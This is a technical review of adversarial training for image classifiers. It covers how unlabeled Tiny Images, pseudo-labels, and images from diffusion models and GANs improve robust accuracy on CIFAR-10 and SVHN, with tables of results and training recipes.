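| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Unlabeled images | 32,000 | 60,000 |
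| Training on the labeled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| Training with true labels for all images | 55.5% | 86.2% |

UAT++ therefore achieved about 94% of the gain from true labels on CIFAR-10 and about 91% on SVHN. The paper reports 97.6% and 97.9%, but those seem to be ratios of the final accuracies rather than of the gains. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000, still far above the 32.5% from training on 4,000 labeled images alone.

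Carmon and colleagues ran a similar test with their 500,000 Tiny Images. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels, robust self-training beat the best published network trained on all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, it was only 2 points behind. These results are somewhat optimistic because the network that selected the Tiny Images was trained on all 50,000 labels. They expected a selection network trained on fewer labels to do nearly as well, but did not test this.

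### Wrong pseudo-labels

To find out how much label error the method tolerates, Uesato and colleagues set aside 20,000 CIFAR-10 images for training the pseudo-labeling classifier. They trained the robust network on another 20,000, of which 4,000 kept their true labels. In one series of experiments, they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones. In the other, they varied the number of images used to train the pseudo-labeling classifier from 500 to 20,000, which lowered its error rate from 48% to 7%. The second kind of error is more realistic because it is systematic, meaning that similar images tend to get the same wrong label.

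Random label errors made little difference up to a rate of 20%. Even with half the labels wrong, accuracy under attack fell by less than 10 points and stayed 8.0 points above the best method without unlabeled images. Systematic errors made little difference up to 23%, and at 48% the network was still 6.3 points above that method. Standard training on the same pseudo-labels was much more sensitive, with clean accuracy falling by nearly 0.8 points for each point of systematic error.

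Uesato and colleagues suggested that fixed targets tolerate labeling errors for much the same reason as TRADES does. In their explanation, even a mislabeled image trains the network to keep its answer stable, and robust networks lose far more test accuracy to instability than to plain misclassification.

In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) concluded instead that poor pseudo-labels are the bottleneck. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, varied the number of unlabeled images and the share of correct labels, and trained a small network, ResNet10, for each combination. Better labels significantly raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

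Their remedy is to train the labeling classifier on the unlabeled images too. They used co-training, which trains two networks side by side, with a loss that rewards them for agreeing on the unlabeled images. Repeatedly retraining one network on its own confident predictions would be simplest, but a single network can hardly correct its own mistakes. After about 350 passes through the data, the two co-trained networks had become practically identical and could no longer correct each other. To keep them different, the group also trained each network on adversarial examples made against the other.

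On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a classifier trained only on the labeled images assigned correct pseudo-labels to about 73% of the unlabeled images, while co-training got 80–90% right, depending on the number of unlabeled images. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the figures were about 82% and 89–92%. Robust networks trained on the co-training labels were clearly more accurate on clean images and under attack.

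Some of the disagreement with Uesato's group probably comes from the error rate, since 27% is just beyond the range in which they saw little effect. The loss matters too, because Zhang, Han and colleagues used either plain adversarial training or TRADES with a β of 1, whereas Carmon's experiment used a β of 6. A smaller β gives more relative weight to the label-dependent part of the loss, so wrong labels should do more damage. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used much smaller networks.

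Improving the pseudo-labels is therefore worth the effort when only a few thousand labels are available. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the standard classifier is wrong on only 4% of test images, so better pseudo-labels would help much less. The larger problem is then images that belong to none of the classes, because any pseudo-label they get is wrong.

### Irrelevant images

Carmon and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant images by mixing their selected images with random Tiny Images, which rarely show any of the ten classes. The total stayed at 500,000, and the network was a smaller one, WRN-40-2, that reached 52.1% under attack without extra images. Accuracy under attack rose with the share of selected images. At 80% the gain was close to the full one, and at 50% it was still noticeable. With only random images it was negligible, but they did no harm either. (Training for certified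 robustness was more sensitive.)

Irrelevant images did do harm in the DeepMind experiments, where Uesato and colleagues selected their Tiny Images differently. They kept the roughly 2 million images whose search keyword matched a CIFAR-10 class, ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary ten-class classifier, and combined the top 100,000, 200,000 or 500,000 with the full CIFAR-10 training set.

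| Extra images | Network depth | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (TRADES) | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and accuracy under the stronger attack by 4.4 points. Uesato and colleagues attributed the drop to the larger share of images from outside the classes. Of the 2 million images left after the keyword filter, a million were for "dog" and only about 50,000 for "deer" or "frog". Some classes had too few images with a classifier confidence of at least 50%, so the group filled the gaps with duplicates.

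Carmon's 500,000 images came from the same collection and gave a large gain. Carmon's selection network had learned to recognize irrelevant images, which may well explain the difference. The two projects also used different losses, batch sizes and networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the selection method.

The table also shows that, at the same network depth, 200,000 extra images added 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.77 under MultiTargeted. The paper's headline gain of 3.72 points requires a network of depth 106. Uesato and colleagues used deeper networks because the shallower ones could no longer fit the enlarged training set. They did not report results for a depth-106 network trained without the extra images, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from depth alone.

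Collecting more images from the same source has limited value. In tests by Carmon et al., 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000, so the gains were diminishing, although the group cautioned that it had not tuned the training for each number of images. Tiny Images also has few relevant images beyond the first 500,000, so a larger selection would be less relevant overall.

### Images from a different source

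Even relevant images can differ from the labeled ones. For example, the people who labeled CIFAR-10 rejected line drawings and pictures with several objects, but an automatic search doesn't. Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by repeating their 4,000-label experiment with 32,000 unlabeled images from Tiny Images. Accuracy under attack was 54.1% when the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10 itself, 48.6% when they came from Tiny Images, and about 32.5% without any. Using Tiny Images therefore lost about a quarter of the improvement that unlabeled CIFAR-10 images gave.

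How different can the source be before the images stop helping? Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, answered this for an extension of the Gaussian model, in which a nonlinear function turns Gaussian noise into an example, as many image generators do. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the means of the two labeled classes in the space of features that the classifier uses, and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ the means of the corresponding unlabeled groups. The theorem requires

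$$\|\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i\| < c_0\,\|\tilde\mu_2-\tilde\mu_1\| \quad \text{for } i = 1 \text{ and } i = 2, \qquad \text{with } c_0 \le \tfrac14$$

The theorem allows each class to have moved by at most a quarter of the distance between the two unlabeled groups. The limit may be smaller, since the theorem does not give the exact value of c₀. Within this limit, each labeled class is more than three times as close to its own unlabeled group as to the other, so a classifier learned from the unlabeled groups still separates the labeled classes.

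If the condition holds and neither unlabeled group is too rare, a constant number of labeled examples and on the order of ε²√d·log d unlabeled ones reduce the robust error to 1% in high dimensions. Apart from the logarithm, the number of unlabeled examples grows at the same rate as when they come from the original source. Deng and colleagues also describe settings in which examples from a different source work better than those from the original. The condition guarantees success, but sources that don't meet it may still help. The condition is also hard to check for real photographs, because nobody knows the right features in advance.

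The group collected 500,000 images in a matter of hours by searching Bing for a few keywords for the CIFAR-10 classes. They called this dataset Cheap-10. Adding it to CIFAR-10 substantially improved robust accuracy, and they describe the results as comparable to those with Tiny Images.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In mid-2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images took the collection offline for good, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had shown that it contained offensive images and used slurs as category names. The creators had automatically copied their search keywords from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database that includes slurs. They decided against cleaning the collection by hand because it had too many images to check, and people often can't tell what a 32-by-32-pixel image shows. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies, so a replacement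 became necessary.

This makes the 2019 experiments hard to repeat in full. Both groups published the subsets they had selected, so someone with those files could rerun the adversarial training, though doing so goes against the creators' request. Without the original collection, nobody can rerun the selection, test whether the eleventh class explains the difference between Carmon's 500,000 images and Uesato's, or apply a stricter limit for near-copies. CIFAR-10 comes from the same collection but is still in general use.

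A new web search avoids the withdrawn collection, but it returns different images each time, and each new set must be checked for copies of test images. It can also bring in offensive material in the same way, since nobody looks through the results.

### Choosing a smaller subset

Half a million extra images also make training slower. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, observed that adversarial training with extra images usually takes 2 to 4 times as many epochs as training without them. They looked for a small subset that would give nearly the same robustness. They could not try every subset, because each trial requires training a network adversarially, so they used the heuristic that the most useful images are those near the classifier's decision boundary. Small changes to an image far from the boundary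 already don't change its predicted class, so the network learns little from it.

The simplest method picks the images that give the classifier's least confident predictions. The method that worked best uses the classifier's internal features, the numbers that the network computes for each image before it outputs a class. It groups the images by these features using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and uses the clusters to find the regions where the classifier is most uncertain. It then adds some images from other regions, because a network trained only on borderline cases could overfit to them.

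Ghosh and colleagues report that training with 5 to 10 times fewer extra images gives nearly the same robust accuracy as training to convergence on the full set, with a total running time 3 to 4 times shorter. On SVHN, where the extra images came from a diffusion model, a tenth of them gave about the same robustness as all of them, in about a quarter of the time.

Carmon's and Uesato's groups did the opposite and kept the images with the most confident predictions. The two rules suit different stages of filtering. In a raw collection such as Tiny Images, choosing by uncertainty would mostly select images that belong to none of the target classes. Once a first filter has removed most of those, the remaining low-confidence images are more likely to be difficult examples of the target classes.

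## Choosing a generator and selecting its images

Researchers who use a generator choose which model to sample from, how many denoising steps to use for each image, and whether to discard some of the images. They usually make these choices using FID, which predicts robust accuracy quite well when comparing images from the same diffusion model, but much less well when comparing different kinds of generator.

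### Sampling steps and FID

Wang and colleagues varied only the number of sampling steps. For each setting, they generated 5 million CIFAR-10 images with EDM, kept the million that scored best with a standard classifier, and trained a WRN-28-10 on these and the original images.

| Steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
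| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25% | 1.99 | 62.33% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

With EDM's corrections, 20 steps take 39 passes through the network.

With the class-conditional model, going from 5 to 10 steps added 5 points of robust accuracy, and going from 10 to 20 added another half point. Beyond 20 steps, both FID and robust accuracy got slightly worse. Most of the differences from 15 steps onward are too small to trust individually, because robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points across five training runs of the 20-step network.

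Even the five-step images helped, since the same network reached only 54.37% without generated images. Sampling time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Generating 5 million class-conditional images on four A100 GPUs took 10.9 hours with 20 steps and 5.4 hours with 10. Using 10 steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy by about half a point.

A second experiment kept the trained diffusion network, an older unconditional one, and replaced its original sampler with EDM's. FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98 in about the same sampling time, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.46%. Lower FID again accompanied higher robust accuracy, but the gain was less than 1 percentage point for a 7-point drop in FID.

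### What class-conditioning adds

At 20 steps, the class-conditional images gave 0.90 points more robust accuracy and 1.36 points more clean accuracy than the unconditional ones. Differences in FID can't explain most of this gain. The ten-step conditional images had a worse FID than the best unconditional ones (2.48 against 1.96) but gave higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%). Within the conditional series, lowering FID from 2.48 to 1.82 added about half a point of robust accuracy. At that rate, the FID difference between the two models at 20 steps would account for only about 0.1 points.

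Class-conditioning also changes where the labels come from. Wang and colleagues pseudo-labeled the unconditional images with a standard WRN-28-10 that had 96.15% test accuracy, and kept the 100,000 images of each class that it classified most confidently. For the conditional images, they requested 500,000 of each class, used the requested class as the label, and used the WRN-28-10 only to select the top-scoring 20%. The conditional model may therefore have helped by producing more useful images or only by supplying better labels. Relabeling the conditional images with the classifier would separate the two effects, but the group did not try this.

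An experiment by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), gives a rough idea of how much the labels matter. They trained on a million images from DDPM, the older diffusion model, and varied the accuracy of the classifier that labeled them. A WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% robust accuracy with a 95.68% accurate labeler and 58.15% with a 74.47% accurate one, a gain of about 0.12 points for each point of labeler accuracy. If the trend is linear, going from the better labeler to a perfect one would add about half a point. The benefit in Wang's experiment was probably smaller, because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on its most confident images. Better labels therefore probably explain some of the 0.9-point difference but not all of it.

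### GANs and diffusion models

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image in a single pass, so sampling is fast. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The best GANs have excellent FID scores.

Gowal and colleagues compared the GANs BigGAN and StyleGAN2 with DDPM and VDVAE, a model that learns to compress images into a short code and decode them. They also included a very crude generator that fits a Gaussian distribution to the pixel values of each class and produces blurry images. For each generator, they sampled a million images and trained a WRN-28-10 with several proportions of real to generated images. The accuracies below are for the best proportion. Without generated images, the network averaged 54.44%.

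| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbor from the same generator | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its images gave 2.56 points less robust accuracy. StyleGAN2's robust accuracy is close to the 57.78% that Wang's group got from five-step EDM images with an FID of 35.54. The two groups' training settings differ somewhat, but if FID were a reliable guide across generators, the large FID difference between StyleGAN2 and five-step EDM should have led to a much larger difference in robust accuracy.

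The third column comes from a simple test that ranked all five generators correctly. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and found each image's nearest neighbor in Inception's feature space among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. With an ideal generator, the neighbors would come from the three sets equally often. If most neighbors are other generated images, the generator's images are either too similar to each other or too far from the real ones. The test also identifies generators whose images are too close to the training set. For example, 90% of the images made by Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, have a training image as their nearest neighbor. Earlier experiments found that Mixup did not improve robust accuracy beyond early stopping, even though its FID of 7.71 is better than BigGAN's. The group warned that distances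 in Inception's feature space are inaccurate, and five generators are a small sample.

The advantage of diffusion models over GANs varies with the dataset. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) compared DDPM-type models with a leading GAN on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-10 reached 53.1% robust accuracy without generated images, 52.5% with StyleGAN images and 60.6% with DDPM images. On CelebA, a collection of faces, robust accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.1% with GAN images and to 63.4% with diffusion images. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, neither kind helped much (28.1% without generated images, 28.2% with BigGAN images and 28.4% with diffusion images).

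StyleGAN images slightly lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Sehwag's group, whereas Gowal's group gained 3.73 points from StyleGAN2. Gowal's group tuned the proportion of real images for each generator, while Sehwag's used the same weighting throughout. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a fixed mix can hide the benefit of a mediocre generator.

Generator quality also matters less for a large classifier. Gowal and colleagues tested this by treating BigGAN images as the real data and training on a mixture of 99% Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images. When the 1% covered all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18. The larger network could still learn from the small share of good images.

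### A bound on the loss of robustness

Why should images from one generator transfer to real photographs better than images from another? Sehwag and colleagues proved a bound that depends only on how far the generated images are from the real ones. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that h gets wrong:

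$$\text{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{x':\,h(x')\ne y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as zero. To compare real data D with generated data D̃, imagine pairing every real image with a generated image of the same class so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. That smallest average is the conditional Wasserstein distance, W(D, D̃). If both distributions contain the classes in the same proportions, then for every classifier

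$$\big|\text{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\text{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\; W(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof starts with a real image x and its generated partner x̃, which share a label, so the same inputs count as errors for both. Going from x̃ to x and then to x's nearest error can't be shorter than going from x̃ straight to its own nearest error, and the same holds with x and x̃ swapped. Their distances to the nearest error therefore differ by at most the distance between x and x̃. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound. For example, if errors lie 10/255 away from generated images on average and W is 3/255, they lie at least 7/255 away from real images on average.

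Sampling more generated images helps the classifier generalize to new images from the same generator, but it doesn't change W. Only a better generator reduces W. Adding real images also helps a little. If a share p of the training distribution is real, the bound shrinks to (1 − p)W.

The theorem has two practical limitations. It concerns the average distance to an error, while benchmarks measure the share of images that withstand a fixed budget, and a change in one need not produce the same change in the other. It is also a worst-case result. Sehwag and colleagues showed that for any classifier, some distribution makes the two sides of the bound equal, but a classifier trained in a particular way might lose much less than the bound allows. They checked the bound numerically on a ten-class Gaussian problem, where they could calculate W, but W is generally hard to estimate from samples of photographs.

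### Measuring distance with a robust discriminator

An ordinary discriminator is a poor substitute for W because it nearly always distinguishes generated images from real ones. Sehwag and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 distinguished DDPM images from CIFAR-10 images 98.3% of the time, and scored at least 99.6% for each of six GANs. They therefore let an attacker change every image within a budget ε before the discriminator classified it. If the generated and real images are close, even a small change makes them hard to distinguish.

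Let A(ε) be the highest accuracy that any discriminator can keep under this attack, with real and generated images in equal numbers. As ε grows, A(ε) falls toward ½, the accuracy of guessing. The group's measure, ARC, is the area between the curve and ½:

$$\text{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty \Big(A(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad W(D,\tilde D)\;\ge\;4\,\text{ARC}(D,\tilde D)$$

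If two partners are a distance r apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint by changing each by r/2. For smaller changes, the pair adds at most ½ to the height of the curve above guessing, so it contributes at most r/2 × ½ = r/4 to the area, which is where the factor of 4 comes from.

The group estimated ARC by adversarially training a ResNet-18 discriminator at each budget. They compared the ranking with a direct measurement by adversarially training a ten-class ResNet-18 on a million generated images alone and testing it on CIFAR-10. All the generators in the table except DDPM are GANs.

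| Generator | Robust accuracy | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC correctly ranked all seven generators by the robust accuracy of classifiers trained on their images. FID misplaced them by an average of 1.7 ranks. WGAN-ALP had the worst FID but the third-highest robust accuracy, while DiffBigGAN had a fairly good FID and the lowest robust accuracy. Computing FID with the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of Inception did not correct the ranking.

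The choice of generator affects robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. With standard training on the same images, the seven networks' clean accuracy ranged from 84.9% to 94.8%, a spread of about 10 points. The spread in robust accuracy was about 21 points.

A perfect ranking of seven generators is unlikely to be luck, but the evidence comes from one dataset and includes only one diffusion model. It doesn't show whether ARC can pick the better of two good diffusion models, which is the choice most researchers now face. A large ARC proves that the distributions are far apart, but because the inequality is one-sided, a small ARC doesn't prove that they are close. ARC also ignores labels, as FID does.

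### Discarding the worst images

Researchers can try to improve a generator's output by keeping only some of the images. Wang's group selected images using the confidence of a standard classifier, as Carmon's group had done with photographs. Wang's group reported no run with a million unselected images, so the effect of selection alone is unknown. But with the same number of training updates, the same network reached 64.05% on 5 million unselected images and 63.35% on a million selected ones. Once researchers have sampled 5 million images, they seem to do better by using all of them than by discarding four fifths.

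Sehwag and colleagues selected generated images by their closeness to real data. They scored 6 million DDPM images with a robust discriminator, sorted them by how clearly they looked generated, and split them into ten equal groups. They trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 images. Training with the group closest to real data gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy than training with the furthest group.

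Keeping the best 10 million of 15 million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.7 points over using 10 million random ones, depending on the network and the type of budget. A gain much smaller than the 4-point difference is to be expected, because that difference is between the two extremes, and discarding a third of the images changes the average only slightly. A stricter cut would raise the average further, but researchers would have to sample many more images to keep the same number.

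The group also tried to remove images with doubtful labels. Three accurate classifiers disagreed about up to 10% of the DDPM images, and some of those were unrealistic or hard even for a person to label. Discarding an image when two classifiers disagreed and neither was at least 90% confident added 0.1 points.

### Guiding the sampler

Selection wastes the computation used to generate discarded images. Guidance is meant to avoid this by steering images toward a desired property during generation. To do this, the sampler also moves the image at each denoising step in a direction that lowers an additional loss.

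*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) uses a contrastive loss for this purpose, which pulls the features of matching images together and pushes those of other images apart. The experiments combined guided sampling with several selection rules. Every combination did better than selecting from the output of DDIM, an unguided sampler, so the guidance improved results beyond what selection alone achieved.

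No selection rule was best in every setting. One rule used entropy, which measures how uncertain a classifier is about an image, and another used the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the classifier's loss responds. In one setting, selecting by entropy gave 53.91% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.47% for gradient norm. In another, gradient norm was slightly better, at 57.11% compared with 56.84%. The baseline was DDIM, so these results don't show how much guidance would add to the better images from EDM.

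### Text-to-image models

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion can produce images of almost any class from a written prompt, so researchers don't have to train a generator for each dataset. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers trained only on images from such models. The classifiers had standard training, with no defense against attacks.

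Networks trained on generated images were much easier to attack than networks trained on photographs. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million real images had 80.12% clean accuracy and 16.71% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255. A ResNet-50 trained on a similar number of generated images had 42.89% clean accuracy and 1.27% under the same attack. The second network started with lower accuracy and also lost a larger share of it when attacked.

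The wording of the prompts made little difference to this weakness. A vision transformer trained on 16 million images reached 51% clean accuracy when the prompts contained only the class name and 60% when they included a caption, but in both cases it kept 17% of that accuracy under a one-step attack. Mixing in real images helped more. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. The model trained only on generated images kept 4% of its accuracy under the one-step attack, while one trained on an equally large mixture of real and generated images kept 12%, the same as one trained only on real images.

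These results are a reason for caution about text-to-image images, but they don't settle how well such images work in adversarial training, which forces the network to resist attacks whatever the source of its images. They do suggest that without adversarial training, even a very large number of realistic images does not make a classifier robust.

### A procedure for a new dataset

For a new dataset, the evidence supports the following approach:

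1. **Start with a class-conditional diffusion model.** Train it on the same labeled images as the classifier. A generator trained on a larger outside collection may do better, but its results then belong in a different comparison.
2. **Choose the number of steps by FID.** Sample 50,000 images at several settings and stop where FID levels off. Wang's group did this for CIFAR-100 and SVHN and chose 25 steps for both. Very low settings are risky, since five steps gave an FID of 24.5 on CIFAR-100 and 125.8 on SVHN.
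3. **Compare different kinds of generator by training on their images.** Adversarially train a small network on a million images from each, and test it on real images held out from the training set. ARC predicts the result of this test, but it needs a separately trained discriminator for every budget, so it probably saves little computation.
4. **Check the labels.** Run a standard classifier on a sample of the images and look at those where it disagrees with the requested class. If the generator is unconditional, use the most accurate classifier available to label the images.
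5. **Leave selection until last.** Use all the images first. If storage or sampling time limits their number, select within each class so that the classes stay balanced, and test the selected set against a random one of the same size.

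## Training on a mix of original and generated images

Once the generated images are labeled, adversarial training proceeds as usual, except that most of each batch comes from the generator. A group at DeepMind developed the basic recipe in 2021, and Wang and colleagues changed the generator and several settings in 2023. Most later work follows the 2023 version.

### The recipe

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

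1. Sample at least a million images from a class-conditional diffusion model, with the same number for every class, and use the requested class as the label.
2. Set aside 1,024 original images for validation.
3. Fill 30% of every training batch with original images and 70% with generated ones. With more than a million generated images, use 20% and 80%.
4. Pad, crop and flip the images at random, which is the usual augmentation for this dataset.
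5. Attack every image in the batch with 10 steps of PGD, then update the network using the TRADES loss with β = 5 and label smoothing of 0.1.
6. Keep a running average of the network's weights, and test the averaged network.
7. After every epoch, measure accuracy on the validation images under a 40-step PGD attack, and keep the best network.

The updates use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate that starts at 0.2 and follows a cosine curve.

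The share of original images in step 3 is the original-to-generated ratio, α. Gowal and colleagues write the objective as a weighted sum,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,\hat y)\big]$$

where ℓ is the highest loss within the perturbation budget and ŷ is the label of a generated image. Simply pooling 50,000 original images with a million generated ones would make the original share less than 5%. A ratio of 0.3 gives each original image nearly nine times the weight of a generated one.

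### The cost of an epoch

A full pass over CIFAR-10 and a million generated images would take 21 times as long as a pass over CIFAR-10 alone. Wang and colleagues instead keep an epoch at 50,000 images, however many they have generated, so it takes as long as an epoch without generated images. At a ratio of 0.3, an epoch consists of 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images. With a batch size of 512, that makes 98 updates, each on about 154 original and 358 generated images.

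Over E epochs, each original image appears αE times on average. Each of M generated images appears

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\cdot 50{,}000\cdot E}{M}$$

times. In 400 epochs at a ratio of 0.3, that is 120 times for an original image and 14 times for each of a million generated ones.

Total training time still goes up, because the best results take many more epochs. Wang's WRN-28-10 took 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100 GPUs with a batch size of 2,048, so 400 epochs take 23 hours and 2,400 take almost six days. Training the larger WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs takes about two weeks on eight A100s.

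### Results from 2021 to 2023

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues were the first to train this way with diffusion images, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They used a million DDPM images, a ratio of 0.3 and 800 epochs. Gowal and colleagues then used 100 million DDPM images, and Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM. All the networks in the table are WRN-70-16.

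| Work | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier DeepMind network | none | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million, DDPM | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The papers by Rebuffi and Gowal come from the same group and share some results, so they are not independent evidence. Wang's result comes from a separate group.

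The last two rows have the same network, batch size and number of epochs, but Wang's network is about 4.6 points more robust with half as many generated images. The generator is the most obvious difference, although the source of the labels and some training settings also changed. The smaller WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% with a million EDM images and 400 epochs, practically the same as the 63.38% that Gowal's group got from it with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs.

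### How many images remove robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs and varied the number of generated images. In the table, "best" is robust accuracy at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, and "last" is robust accuracy at the end of training. The formula above, with a ratio of 0.3, gives the values in the second column.

| Generated images | Appearances of each | Best | Last |
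|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy peaked after 91 epochs and then fell 9 points because of robust overfitting. The drop was less than a point with 200,000 generated images. With 500,000, there was no drop, and accuracy peaked at epoch 395.

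Without generated images, the training loss approached zero, and by the end of training robust accuracy was nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. As the number of generated images grew, the network fitted its training data less closely and did better on the test set.

In every run with generated images, each original image still appeared 120 times. This repetition seems to do little harm when the rest of the batch consists of images that repeat much less often.

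A large number of images is not enough if the generator is poor. Rebuffi and colleagues trained with a million images from each of DDPM, BigGAN and VDVAE, and only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting. The other two sets are probably much less varied.

Beyond a million images, the gains in the table are small. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the WRN-28-10, but the length of the run also matters. In 400 epochs, the trainer draws only 14 million generated images, so enlarging the generated set from 20 to 50 million hardly changes how many different images the network trains on. The 0.26-point difference between those two rows could easily be due to chance.

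### Longer training makes use of larger sets

With 20 million generated images and a batch size of 2,048, robust accuracy was 63.69% in a run of 400 epochs, 65.66% in one of 800, 67.14% in one of 1,600 and 67.31% in one of 2,400. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

The number of images matters more in these longer runs. With 400 epochs of training, 20 million images gave only 0.22 points more than 5 million. With 1,600 epochs and a batch size of 2,048, the gain was 0.80 points (67.14% against 66.34%). Fifty million images gave 67.17% in the same number of epochs, so the last 30 million barely helped the WRN-28-10. Choosing the number of images, the network size and the length of training together requires scaling laws.

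Early stopping was essential without extra data but hardly matters with it. In Wang's six runs with 20 million images, robust accuracy at the best and last epochs differed by at most 0.3 points. Wang's group still used early stopping as a precaution. The generator had also trained on the validation images, so the validation accuracies may be slightly too high.

### Choosing the ratio

Generated images add variety at the cost of some realism, so the best ratio depends on how good the generator is.

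With the Gaussian fit, their crudest generator, Gowal and colleagues got the highest robust accuracy when 80% of the images in each batch were original. Any original share from 50% to 90% was better than using no generated images, but robust accuracy dropped when the share was below 50%. By contrast, training only on a million DDPM images gave higher robust accuracy than training only on the 50,000 original images.

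Wang and colleagues found the same for EDM images. With a million images, a ratio of 0.3 was best. With 5 million, 0.2 did better than 0.3 in all three settings they compared, by 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05 points. Differences this small are within the usual variation between runs, so the exact ratio matters little once the generator is good.

### β and label smoothing

Raising β in the TRADES loss normally increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Wang's group found that, with a million generated images, raising β beyond about 5 no longer improved robust accuracy.

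| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

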